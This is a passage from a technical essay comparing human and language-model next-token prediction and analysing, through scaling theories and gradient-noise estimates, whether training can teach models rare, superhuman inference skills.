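Someone who always bets evenly keeps the starting capital and scores 4.75 bits per character. Twelve people each spent about five hours betting on 75 characters from the Jefferson biography and scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits. At those odds, the best bettor would have turned one dollar into about 10⁷⁸ dollars. Mahoney notes that people tend to bet too much on unlikely events, which raises their scores.

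In *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) had 683 people play the guessing game online, collecting 172,954 predictions about sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The lowest upper bound they measured was 1.41 bits, and they extrapolated to 1.22 bits for unlimited context. They also found that small samples can make the estimate too low. Shannon's figures at 100 characters came from only 100 predictions.

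Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) ran the same test on LLaMA-7B in *LLMZip*, using text in the same 27-character alphabet, although the model had trained on normal text with capitals and punctuation.

| Predictor | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's subject | Jefferson biography | between 0.6 and 1.3 |
| Cover and King's twelve subjects | Jefferson biography | 1.29 to 1.90 |
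| Ren and colleagues' 683 subjects | newspaper sentences | at most 1.41 measured, 1.22 extrapolated |
| LLaMA-7B | a book newly released online | 0.85 |
| LLaMA-7B | Wikipedia, probably in its training data | 0.71 |

The texts differ, so small gaps mean little. But LLaMA-7B, a small model by 2023 standards, predicted far better than any individual bettor, even on the new book.

### Guessing the next token

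*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on the task models are trained to do, predicting tokens of web text rather than letters of a biography. The text came from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

In the first experiment, 60 people read random passages and guessed the most likely next token, seeing the correct one after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has 125 million parameters, beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored only 26% to 32%.

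Some of the gap came from the format, since players had no experience of guessing the pieces of words that a tokenizer produces. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, people came much closer to the models. Even so, in an earlier study that Shlegeris and colleagues cite, GPT-2 got 36% right on a podcast transcript, while 50 people together got 28%.

Comparing losses requires people's probabilities as well as their best guesses. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the second experiment asked for ratios. Each of 54 people saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, one real and one generated by GPT-2 small, and chose how likely the first was to be the real one from 11 options between 1% and 99%. If h(x) is the probability a person would give to token x, and y is the real token, then

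h(y) = 1 ÷ (sum over all tokens x of h(x)/h(y))

The ratios for a few likely tokens are enough to estimate the sum. The researchers used 1,640 answers to estimate people's perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A predictor with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. People had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters.

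This estimate is rough. When the researchers tested the method on models whose loss they knew, its estimates were up to half a bit too low, so people may be worse than this one suggests. On the other hand, some players found the scoring confusing, and none could choose odds more extreme than 99 to 1. One of the researchers later called the first version of the results slightly overstated and was no longer sure that GPT-2 small beats people, but was still confident that people lose badly to the smallest base models in practical use. Shlegeris and colleagues also acknowledge that with enough practice some people might beat models as large as GPT-Neo-1.3B.

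Nobody has trained for next-token prediction as professionals train for chess or Go. The participants in *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* were ordinary people with a few hours of practice at most. A commenter on the original post points out that when we call a Go program superhuman, we are comparing it with the best of many people who have practised for years.

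### Where the figure of 0.7 bits came from

For decades most researchers assumed that people predicted text better than machines. In the 1990s Kontoyiannis, then at Stanford, began a technical note by asking why humans were so much more efficient than machines at estimating entropy. In 2020 Gwern still took 0.7 bits per character as the human level that models had yet to reach. In a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern acknowledged that human benchmarks were scarce and guessed that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person. If so, matching people would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation.

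The figure of 0.7 is close to Shannon's lower bound, the lowest entropy consistent with the guesses, but no subject in these experiments was shown to score that well. The people who had to state their confidence by betting scored about 1.3 at best.

Whether people or models predict better depends on which of the two human figures is used. A token in OpenWebText is about 4.5 characters long, so 0.7 bits per character corresponds to a perplexity of about 9 per token, and 1.3 bits to about 58. On test text from the Pile, Shlegeris and colleagues measured perplexities of 29 for GPT-Neo-125M and 12 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Both models therefore predict worse than a person at 0.7 bits per character but better than a person at 1.3. The comparison is crude, since the texts and alphabets differ, but it accounts for most of the conflict.

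A second circulating figure puts human perplexity at 12 per word, against 20.5 for GPT-3. It comes from a 2017 study in which people rated how human various sentences sounded. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings of weak models and extrapolated it far beyond them to the level of human writing. Nobody in the study predicted any words, so it measured how well people write rather than how well they predict.

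### Better on average, worse at reasoning

Models still reasoned badly when they passed people on average loss, so average loss is a poor measure of inference. People wrote more coherent text than GPT-2. TinyLlama, which is about the size of GPT-Neo-1.3B, failed most GSM8K problems even after extra training on mathematics.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 tokens, a model does half a bit better than a person on each of 900 and three bits worse on each of the other 100. The model gains 450 bits and loses 300, so it is 150 bits better overall, even though the 100 tokens might be the only ones that take any thought. A model that is superhuman on average can still have plenty to gain from inferences that people find easy. Passing the human average therefore does not mark the point where training begins to reward superhuman inference.

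Much of the models' lead comes from assigning accurate probabilities to very many words. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) studied why models' probabilities predict the effort of reading a word better than people's guesses do. They found evidence that the models' probabilities are finer-grained, distinguish words of similar meaning and are more accurate for rare words. If 100 people guess the next word and none says "heron", we can't tell whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in a million. When "heron" comes next, a predictor that gave it one in a million has about 10 bits more loss on that word than one that gave it one in a thousand.

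People and models also expect different words. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) used 3,085 sentence openings, each of which at least 100 people had continued with one word. Where about three-quarters of people gave the same word, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model gave that word a probability of only about 25%. Jacobs and Grobol suspect that the model is badly calibrated, but the word that first comes to mind is often not the one an author writes, so a good predictor of text should not match people's guesses exactly.

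Models can also use far more context than the letter-guessing games provided. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured four models with up to 8 billion parameters. With 100 characters of context, the models' losses on web pages were within Shannon's bounds, and the losses kept falling slowly as context grew to about 10,000 characters. A model can benefit from the extra context by reusing a name or phrase from several pages back, without reasoning any better.

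### Predicting the results of experiments

Average loss reflects inference along with everything else that affects prediction, so a better test would isolate predictions that depend on inference. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built such a test, BrainBench, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and had neuroscientists write a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a substantially different result. Models and human experts then had to pick the real abstract from each pair.

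The researchers measured each model's perplexity on both versions, without having it write out any reasoning, and counted the less surprising version as its choice. On 200 pairs, 15 models averaged 81.4%, while 171 human experts, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty, averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from the fifth of people who rated themselves most expert on each item raised the human score to 66.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the human average is about what someone would score by knowing 27% of the answers and guessing the rest. Matching the models' average that way would require knowing about 63%.

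Luo and colleagues found no signs that the models had memorised the abstracts in training, such as text that is hard to compress but very easy for the model to predict. The Gettysburg Address did show such signs. The models did no better on papers from early in the year, which were more likely to have circulated as drafts. They used the background and methods as well as any odd wording in the altered sentences, since they did much worse when given only the sentences containing the altered result. They also did worse when the other sentences were replaced with ones from different papers in the same subfield.

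This is good evidence that text prediction can yield forecasts that experts fail to make, but weaker evidence of deep inference. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones, which would be surprising if the test needed long chains of reasoning. Further training on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers improved one of these smaller models, as we would expect if performance depended mainly on wide reading. An expert may have read a few thousand papers, whereas a model can learn weak regularities, such as which brain regions tend to respond to which tasks, from far more.

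The items that were hard for models also tended to differ from those that were hard for people. Item difficulty for a model correlated at only 0.15 with item difficulty for people, against 0.75 between two models. This suggests that the models were not simply reasoning as experts do and going a few steps further, because the items experts found easy should then mostly have been easy for the models too.

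A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), trained models on scientific text in reverse order, and these models also excelled at BrainBench. It concludes that language models are general pattern learners that do not depend on the structure of human language. A model can learn the link between a method and its usual result in either direction, so the finding fits the explanation that models predict well because they have read widely. Shannon had shown that the entropy of a text is the same in both directions, and found that a person guessing letters backwards did only slightly worse than one guessing forwards.

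BrainBench does not show how well experts could do with more time. A neuroscientist with a week and a library could look up similar experiments and might close much of the gap. The models were superhuman in speed and probably in breadth of reading, but it is still unknown whether they drew any conclusion that no expert could reach.

### Identifying the writer

A text also contains clues about its author, and a model that picks them up can predict the author's next words better. Yudkowsky's listener who half-expects a made-up word is an extreme case. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested a milder one, whether a model can infer personal details such as location, age and occupation from someone's Reddit comments.

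Across 520 profiles, GPT-4's first guess was right for about 85% of the details, and one of its top three guesses was right for about 95%. In one of the study's examples, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. Anyone who knows the term can infer the city, but few people also know thousands of similar local details.

This experiment can't show that models surpass people at the task, because people wrote the answers used to score the model. They could search the web and see which forums the comments came from, while the model had only the comments. The model's clear advantage was in cost and speed. The researchers estimated that it took about 1/240 as long as a person. GPT-4 could also write out its reasoning before it answered, so its score is weak evidence of what it could infer within one forward pass.

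Naming the author outright is a different task. Even a perfect judge may be unsure which of a thousand possible writers produced a short text, because several of them could have written it. A model trained on the work of all thousand would have an advantage over a person who has read ten of them, even if the two were equally good at inference. A fair test of inference would give people the same samples of each writer's work that the model had, and enough time to study them.

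### Outplaying the players in the training data

In chess, a model can be compared directly with the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the moves in online games between human players, leaving out games by players above a certain rating. A model trained on players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,500. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 500 points higher than an opponent is expected to score about 95% against them.

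The improvement appeared when the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours the likeliest moves. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each move as often as the model predicts people would play it. Near zero, it nearly always picks the most likely one. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the rest divide evenly among six bad ones. A program that always plays the most common move would find the best one every time, compared with 40% of the time for a typical player.

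A commenter had earlier offered this explanation for the Maia chess networks. It requires no inference beyond the players' own, but it works only if the players make different mistakes. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less diverse data.

Training does not reward the better play, either. In the example, the best possible prediction still gives each bad move a probability of 10% and has a loss of about 2.5 bits. A model that was certain of the best move would play better chess but have an infinite loss whenever a person blundered. Where most players make the same mistake, it is also the model's most likely move.

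## Are rarely needed skills learned last?

Models generally learn common skills before rare ones, but the order also depends on how hard a skill is and which other skills the model already has. If frequency alone decided the order, models would learn superhuman inference near the end of training or not at all, because so little text requires it.

### The quanta model

Michaud and colleagues treat what a network learns as a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. Continuing a sequence of numbers might be one quantum and recalling a particular fact another. The model makes three assumptions:

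1. The network either has a skill or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which skills it has.
2. Some skills lower the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.
3. The share of tokens that call for a skill falls as a power of the skill's rank in this order.

In symbols, the skill of rank k helps with a share of tokens equal to

p(k) = k^−(1+α) / Z

where α is a positive constant and Z makes the shares add up to one. If α is 0.4, text calls for the tenth skill about 25 times less often than the first, and for the thousandth about 16,000 times less often.

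To get from here to a law for the loss, suppose that each token needs exactly one skill. Its loss is b before the network has that skill and a afterwards. A network with the n most common skills then has an average loss of

L = a + (b − a) × (combined share of all skills beyond rank n)

For large n, that combined share is close to n^−α / (αZ), the area under the frequency curve beyond n. So

L = floor + C × n^−α

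where the floor is a, and C is (b − a)/(αZ). Each new skill lowers the loss in a sudden step, but there are so many small steps that the total looks like a smooth curve.

Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as many skills. That is about 7 times as many if α is 0.35, the parameter exponent in the Chinchilla refit, and more than 4,000 times as many if α is 0.083, the value Michaud and colleagues measured for the Pythia models. The exponents differ so much partly because the Pythia figure appears to describe the fall in total loss, without subtracting the irreducible loss.

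### Exponents for parameters and data

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count N. The reducible loss is then proportional to N^−α.

For data, Michaud and colleagues assume a threshold: the network learns a skill once the training text contains some fixed number of examples that use it, written τ. A training set of D tokens contains about D × p(k) examples of the skill of rank k. The rarest skill the network learns is therefore the one for which D × p(n) = τ. Solving for n gives

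n proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(1+α))

reducible loss proportional to D^(−α/(1+α))

The theory thus always predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters. DeepMind's original Chinchilla fit agreed with this in direction. Its parameter exponent of 0.339 implies a data exponent of 0.253, and the fitted value was 0.285. In the refit, the parameter exponent implies a data exponent of 0.258, but the fitted value was 0.366, which is larger than the parameter exponent. Michaud and colleagues, who wrote before the refit, compared exponents from many studies and found them too messy to support or contradict the theory.

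### How rare a skill can training reach?

Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill. A run on 30 trillion tokens would include that many examples of a skill that comes up once in 30 billion tokens, so the model could learn it. With ten times as much text, it could learn skills ten times rarer. Inferences needed once in a million tokens would have far more than 1,000 examples in either run.

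On this calculation, rarity is a weak objection to superhuman inference, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The threshold of 1,000 is only an illustration, and it surely varies from skill to skill. A skill that takes a million examples would have to come up once in 30 million tokens.
- The examples must have something in common that the network can learn, unlike long numbers paired with their prime factors.
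- The network must have room for the skill after storing everything more common.
- The network must keep what it gains from one example until the next. With batches as large as DeepSeek's, a skill that comes up once in 30 billion tokens would appear in about one batch in 320.

The last assumption matters because Michaud and colleagues derived the threshold for training that repeats the same data many times. For a single pass, they assume instead that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. This gives the same exponent but leaves out forgetting between examples.

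Tests on rare words provide some direct support. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tested small language models on words of different frequencies and found that they did much worse on rare words than on frequent ones. Increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million words, without changing model size, improved the models' grasp of the rare words. This is what we would expect if there were a threshold, though knowing a word requires much less inference than, say, predicting the result of an experiment.

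### A test with 500 known skills

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, so that they knew every skill in advance. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is on, indicating which subtask applies. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three positions among the other 100 bits, and the answer is whether those three bits contain an odd or an even number of ones. The network has to learn the three positions from examples.

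With α set to 0.4, the most common subtask made up about a third of the examples, and the rarest appeared about once in 17,000. The researchers trained small networks with a single hidden layer, in batches of 20,000 examples. The loss on each subtask stayed level for a while and then dropped. These drops came roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common subtasks, while the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly along a power law. Networks learned more of the subtasks when they were larger or trained on larger datasets.

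A subtask that was ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn, rather than the predicted ten times. The loss therefore fell faster than predicted, with an exponent for training steps of about 0.45 instead of 0.29.

The task itself also partly caused the sudden drops. Someone who knows two of the three bits still has only a 50% chance of guessing whether the total is odd, so partial knowledge doesn't lower the loss. In most inference from text, partial knowledge does help, as when a reader who spots two of three clues in a detective story can already narrow down the suspects.

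### Looking for skills inside a language model

Nobody has a list of the skills that ordinary text requires, so Michaud and colleagues tried to find them by sorting tokens into groups. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, leaving out many that it could copy from earlier in the text. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. A clustering program then grouped tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions, because the model was probably using the same internal mechanism to predict them.

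Many of the clusters made sense. One contained numbered lists and other sequences in which the model had to supply the next number, even though the numbers were all different. When the researchers ranked the clusters by size, the sizes fell roughly as a power of rank, with an exponent of 1.24. Given the Pythia exponent of 0.083, the theory predicts 1.08.

They call this evidence tentative and put the uncertainty in the exponent at 0.2 or more. On the parity data, where they had set the exponent to 1.4, the same method returned about 1.1. The language-model result is also compatible with the very different exponent of 1.35 that the Chinchilla refit would imply. A sample of 10,000 well-predicted tokens can't show anything about skills needed once in a million tokens, let alone once in 30 billion.

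### Do real tokens improve in steps?

If each token depended on a single skill, its loss should drop once, at the model size where that skill first appears. Michaud and colleagues found some tokens like this, but the loss on most fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens draw on many skills, each helping a little. They also acknowledge that learning may be gradual, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units.

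Wang and colleagues found much more abrupt learning in over 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They fitted each token's loss with an S-shaped curve that starts level, drops once and levels off. When they repeated a run with different random seeds, the same token's loss dropped at about the same point. Once aligned by timing, the drops had nearly the same shape for code, mathematics and general web pages. How fast the total loss fell therefore depended mainly on how many tokens' losses were dropping at that point, and that number shrank as training went on. The loss on rarer tokens tended to drop later.

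The two findings conflict less than they seem to. An S-shaped curve has only one drop, so fitting it to a noisy record finds the largest fall and smooths over any smaller ones. Wang and colleagues say they use the curve to extract the main event, not to claim that losses follow it exactly. Michaud and colleagues had one run at each of a few sizes, and they note that noise could make smooth progress look abrupt. A token whose loss had one main drop and several smaller ones would fit both accounts.

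For superhuman inference, the small gains matter most, because they let training start building a skill long before it is complete.

Developers can also change the order in which a model learns skills by choosing different text. Wang and colleagues picked out passages with many tokens whose loss was due to drop in the next stretch of training and showed them to the model more often. The loss on validation text fell 11% faster. Whether a skill meets the threshold depends on how often it comes up in the training mixture, which may be very different from how often it comes up in everything people have written.

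### Difficulty and prerequisites

Wang and colleagues also trained a network on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common. It learned the shortest first and the longest last, so frequency could not have caused this order.

A theory published in September 2026 combines frequency with difficulty. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) give each missing skill a priority:

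priority = demand ÷ conditional complexity

Demand is the share of examples that need the skill. Conditional complexity is how hard the skill is to acquire, given the skills the network already has. For instance, computing the eighth power of a number would be hard for a network to learn directly, but once it can square a number, it only has to apply that step three times.

A rare skill can therefore be learned before a common one. Suppose one skill comes up once in a million tokens and has a complexity of 1, while another comes up once in 10 million but has a complexity of 0.05, because the network already has most of the parts. The second has twice the priority.

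Minniti and colleagues tested this on parity tasks. Among 64 equally complex tasks, the network learned the more frequent ones earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between a task's frequency and how early it was learned. In another experiment, some tasks built on others. When the basic and advanced tasks appeared about equally often in training, the network learned the basic ones first. When the advanced tasks appeared five times as often as the basic ones, it mostly learned the advanced ones first, apparently through a direct solution that skipped the basic step.

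Some of their tasks required two skills, and on one of these the loss fell in two stages. After the network learned the first skill, it could predict the answer with certainty half the time and did no better than chance the other half, so the loss paused at half a bit. It reached zero once the network learned the second skill. When the loss on a token in real text falls at several points in training, the cause could be the same, with many more skills involved.

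They also trained a small transformer to write out numbers in words, using only 300 examples. It did worst on numbers such as 3002, which have zeros in the middle and were scarce in the training data. The skills they recovered from the network's training record mostly appeared in the predicted order, with rarer ones later. They have not yet tested the theory on natural language.

Released language models learn skills in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and recorded when each first passed a fixed accuracy on each of 91 short tasks. Some tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and others chained simple steps, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models learned to copy early, then to change case and word form, then to translate, and multi-step arithmetic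 was among the last skills they learned. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81, even though some of the models had trained on quite different text.

In 54 of 76 comparisons, models learned the chained task no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 they learned it before one part, and in 3 before both, so models usually follow this order but not always. A model with a billion parameters could eventually learn all of these tasks, so the results can't show whether the same order holds for skills that people lack.

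### How long does a rare skill have to wait?

Even when more common skills are learned first, a skill that is ten times rarer may not take ten times as long to learn. Liu, Liu, Michaud and colleagues (*Physics of Skill Learning*, 2025) trained a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took only about twice as long, and the network made rapid progress on it only after finishing the common one. The researchers call this the domino effect and found that it also occurs when one task depends on another.

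They trace the effect of frequency to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. With plain gradient descent, each change is proportional to the gradient, so the time before the network learns the rare task grows roughly in proportion to the task's rarity. A rule at the other extreme moves every parameter by a fixed amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. The common task determines nearly all the signs until the network has learned it. The rare task then determines the signs, and the network learns it with full-size steps. Adam, a widely used optimizer, falls between these extremes.

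The paper describes this as competition for a limited resource:

a skill's share of each step = p × u ÷ (sum of p × u over all skills + waste)

Here p is how often the skill comes up, and u is how much of it the network still has to learn, from 1 down to 0. The waste term is movement that helps no skill. It is larger when gradients are noisier or batches are smaller.

Noise makes a very large difference for rare skills. The table shows the share of each step that goes to the last unlearned skill, with no waste and with an illustrative waste of 0.1.

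| How often the last skill comes up | Share with no waste | Share with waste of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 example in 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 100% | 0.001% |

Unpredictable tokens keep the noise from going away, so the domino effect should speed up learning of moderately rare skills much more than of the very rare ones that superhuman inference would involve. Real text also always leaves another common skill to improve, so the gradient never comes from a rare skill alone.

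The simplest version of the domino theory predicts equal exponents for parameters and data. The exponents in the Chinchilla refit, 0.35 and 0.37, are closer to this prediction than to the quanta model's. The paper doesn't claim that the theory fully describes how language models scale.

It also considers a network that doesn't have room for every skill. A simplified model with 10 parameters and up to 100 skills never learned some of them. On a few, it did worse than random guessing, because the adjustments that helped common skills happened to harm them. A network may therefore never learn a rare skill, however long it trains.

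### Progress that the loss doesn't show

A model can also learn parts of a skill before its loss falls noticeably. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on ten problems, such as binary addition and searching a network of connected points, in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*. On six of them, the loss barely improved over a wide range of training budgets and then fell quickly.

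The researchers used probes to look for intermediate results that a standard algorithm would need, such as the digit carried from one column to the next in addition. Some of these were already in the network's activations while the loss was flat. The network also depended on them. When Naidu and colleagues erased the carry from a network that could add 16-bit numbers, its loss rose from almost zero to 0.03, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. But not every feature mattered this much, and some that depend on each other appeared at the same time instead of in sequence.

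These networks were trained on the same task in every example. A language model learning a rare skill would spend nearly all its training on other things, and those updates might undo partly learned components of the skill before they became useful. The components are more likely to survive if common tasks use them too.

### Combining skills that never appeared together

Some rare inferences may need no examples of their own, because they are new combinations of common skills. Arora and Goyal argue that a model can master combinations it has never seen. With 1,000 skills, there are about 8 trillion possible sets of five. If each set needed 1,000 examples, a model would need more than 8 quadrillion examples, far more than 30 trillion training tokens could provide.

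Arora and Goyal's argument starts from the loss on new text. Suppose every passage needs a random set of skills, so that most new passages need a set that was missing from the training data. If the model still understands nearly all of these passages, it must be able to combine skills in ways that it didn't see in training. Because the sets are random, its failures can't all be concentrated in a few unusual combinations. Arora and Goyal calculate that when the reducible loss falls by half, as it does with roughly ten times the parameters and data, the model handles pairs of skills as well as it previously handled single ones.

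Combining separately learned knowledge could lead to superhuman inference without any training pressure toward it. A diagnosis might depend on a drug interaction, a regional diet and a statistical correction, with no single doctor knowing about all three. A model could learn about each one separately from ordinary text, and the gradient would come from passages that people find easy. The rarity of the full combination would then matter much less than the quanta model suggests.

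The argument assumes that skills mix at random, and this is its weak point. In real text, pharmacology mostly appears alongside other medicine, and a model can have a low average loss even if it fails on every unusual combination. Combining skills also gets less reliable as the number of steps grows. If each step is right 95% of the time and mistakes are independent, all ten steps in a chain are right only about 60% of the time. And combining skills can't supply one that the model lacks, such as a fast way to factor large numbers.

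## How strong is the gradient toward superhuman inference?

The gradient toward any one rare inference is tiny, but a long training run can repeat it hundreds of thousands of times. Whether the repetitions add up depends mostly on how much training on other text disturbs the same parameters, and on whether a half-learned version of the skill improves predictions. Nobody has measured either factor for an inference beyond human ability, so any estimate must rely on assumed numbers.

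### A worked estimate

Suppose a superhuman skill saves 3 bits on one token in 100 million. Its effect on the average loss is

3 bits ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.00000003 bits per token

A strong base model might have 0.15 bits of reducible loss per token, well within the range the floor estimates allow. The skill would account for a five-millionth of that, too little to show on any training curve. But a run on 30 trillion tokens would contain 300,000 tokens that require the skill, 300 times a threshold of 1,000 examples.

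The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Gain in average loss (bits per token) | Share of reducible loss | Examples in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 5 million | 300,000 |
| The skill saves 0.3 bits | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 50 million | 300,000 |
| Reducible loss is 0.015 bits | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 500,000 | 300,000 |
| The run has ten times as much text | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 5 million | 3 million |
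| The skill comes up once in a million tokens | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 50,000 | 30 million |
| The skill comes up once in 10 billion tokens | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 500 million | 3,000 |

Researchers know the floor poorly, but it affects only the skill's share of the reducible loss. The tokens that need the skill produce the same gradient whether the rest of the reducible loss is large or small. The floor limits how many such skills text can reward, since 0.15 bits of reducible loss leaves room for 5 million of them, but it has little effect on whether a model learns any particular one. The skill's frequency matters most because it changes every column of the table, and nobody knows what it is.

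### Signal and noise

Counting examples leaves out all the other tokens, which also push on the parameters. The pushes from unpredictable tokens average zero, but in any finite sample they don't cancel completely. The remainder grows with the square root of their number, so a million random pushes of equal size typically add up to about as much as a thousand pushes in the same direction.

To acquire the skill, the network's parameters would have to move in certain directions. Suppose every token in the run pushes with a force of one unit along one such direction, and the skill's tokens always push forward while the rest push at random. The skill then contributes 300,000 units and the noise about 5.5 million, so the signal is lost.

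Real tokens don't all push on the same parameters. If only a share u of them affects this direction, then

signal ÷ noise = f × √(D/u)

where f is the frequency of the skill and D is the number of tokens in the run.

| Share of tokens that affect the direction | Signal | Typical noise | Signal ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300,000 | 5,500,000 | 0.055 |
| 1 in 100 | 300,000 | 550,000 | 0.55 |
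| 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 55,000 | 5.5 |

So the same skill at the same frequency can be hopeless to learn or quite learnable, depending on how much of the network it shares with ordinary text. This is only a sketch, because in a real network common tokens also pull a parameter back when it drifts somewhere that harms their predictions, and a skill needs many coordinated changes instead of one. The formula does show that frequency matters more than the length of the run, since making a skill ten times more common helps as much as training on a hundred times more text.

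The standard measure of this noise comes from McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. They define the gradient noise scale, in its simplest form, as

noise scale = total variance of the gradient across examples ÷ squared length of the average gradient

In a batch of this size, the random error in the gradient is about as large as the gradient itself. Their theory also gives the progress per step, as a fraction of what an unlimited batch would achieve:

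progress = 1 ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

A batch as large as the noise scale achieves half the maximum improvement per step, one ten times smaller achieves 9%, and one ten times larger achieves 91%. Across tasks, the largest useful batch varied from about 20 images for a simple image model to more than 10 million observations for a program that plays the video game Dota. The noise scale usually predicted this size to within a factor of about ten. The noise scale also grew during training, because the average gradient shrinks as a model improves while the noise stays roughly constant. McCandlish and colleagues suggest that a model may learn the easy things first, "leaving a long tail of more complicated things to learn".

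They also warn that different components of the gradient can have very different noise scales. In the sketch above, the noise scale along the skill's own direction is u/f², which is 10 quadrillion tokens if every token affects the direction and a trillion if one in 10,000 does. Both are far larger than any batch, so a single step contains almost no usable information about the skill, and only a large part of the whole run could reveal it.

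For language models, the measured noise scale is a poor guide even to ordinary training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training saved versions of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, at several batch sizes. The largest harmless batch size rose quickly early in training, then levelled off at about 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated this size by several orders of magnitude. The noise scale's derivation assumes plain gradient descent and a loss that curves equally in every direction, and language-model training satisfies neither assumption.

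*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule of thumb from earlier work that sets the batch-size limit at 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For 30 trillion training tokens, the limit is about 50 million, roughly half of DeepSeek's largest batch, though the study applied the rule only to runs of up to 152 billion tokens. All these limits describe the average gradient, which common tokens dominate. Larger batches don't by themselves help the network learn a rare skill, because it still sees the same tokens in fewer steps.

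### How optimizers treat rare signals

With the raw gradient, the time a model takes to learn a skill grows roughly in proportion to the skill's rarity. Developers rarely apply the raw gradient, though, and optimizers such as Adam shorten the delay. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect for rare words in a small GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia articles. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on all of them. Smaller models showed the same gap even when every step used the whole dataset, so sampling noise was not the cause. In the paper's toy model, where each word has its own parameter, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient learns rare and common words equally fast. If a rare skill shares parameters with common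 ones, the model would still have to learn the common ones first, as in the domino theory.

Muon, a newer optimizer, goes further than Adam in equalizing updates. It treats each layer's parameters as a matrix, splits the update into independent directions, and makes their strengths roughly equal. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared in the training text far more often than others. Every optimizer did well on the people who appeared often. On the rare ones, Muon learned faster and more evenly than Adam, and plain gradient descent struggled. Most of Muon's advantage came from the parts of the network that store facts, so this is evidence about recalling rare facts and only weak evidence about rare inference.

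Researchers disagree about whether the weak directions that Muon amplifies are signal or noise. Goyal and Ramkumar (2026), in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, amplified only some of the directions while training a small language model on web pages. The final loss was 3.40 nats with Adam, 3.28 with Muon, and 3.31 when they amplified all but the few strongest directions. Those weaker directions held only about 13% of the update by squared size, and the paper concludes that they are "not noise". *HTMuon* (2026) argues that noise often dominates such directions, so giving them all equal weight can hurt late in training. In its test, an exact version of Muon did worse than the usual approximation, which leaves the noisier directions slightly weaker.

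Neither result covers skills as rare as the one in the estimate. Goyal and Ramkumar trained on 0.8 billion tokens, which would contain about eight examples of that skill. An optimizer can amplify a faint signal without also amplifying the noise only if the signal stands out in the recent batches it averages over.

### Skills that reward no partial progress

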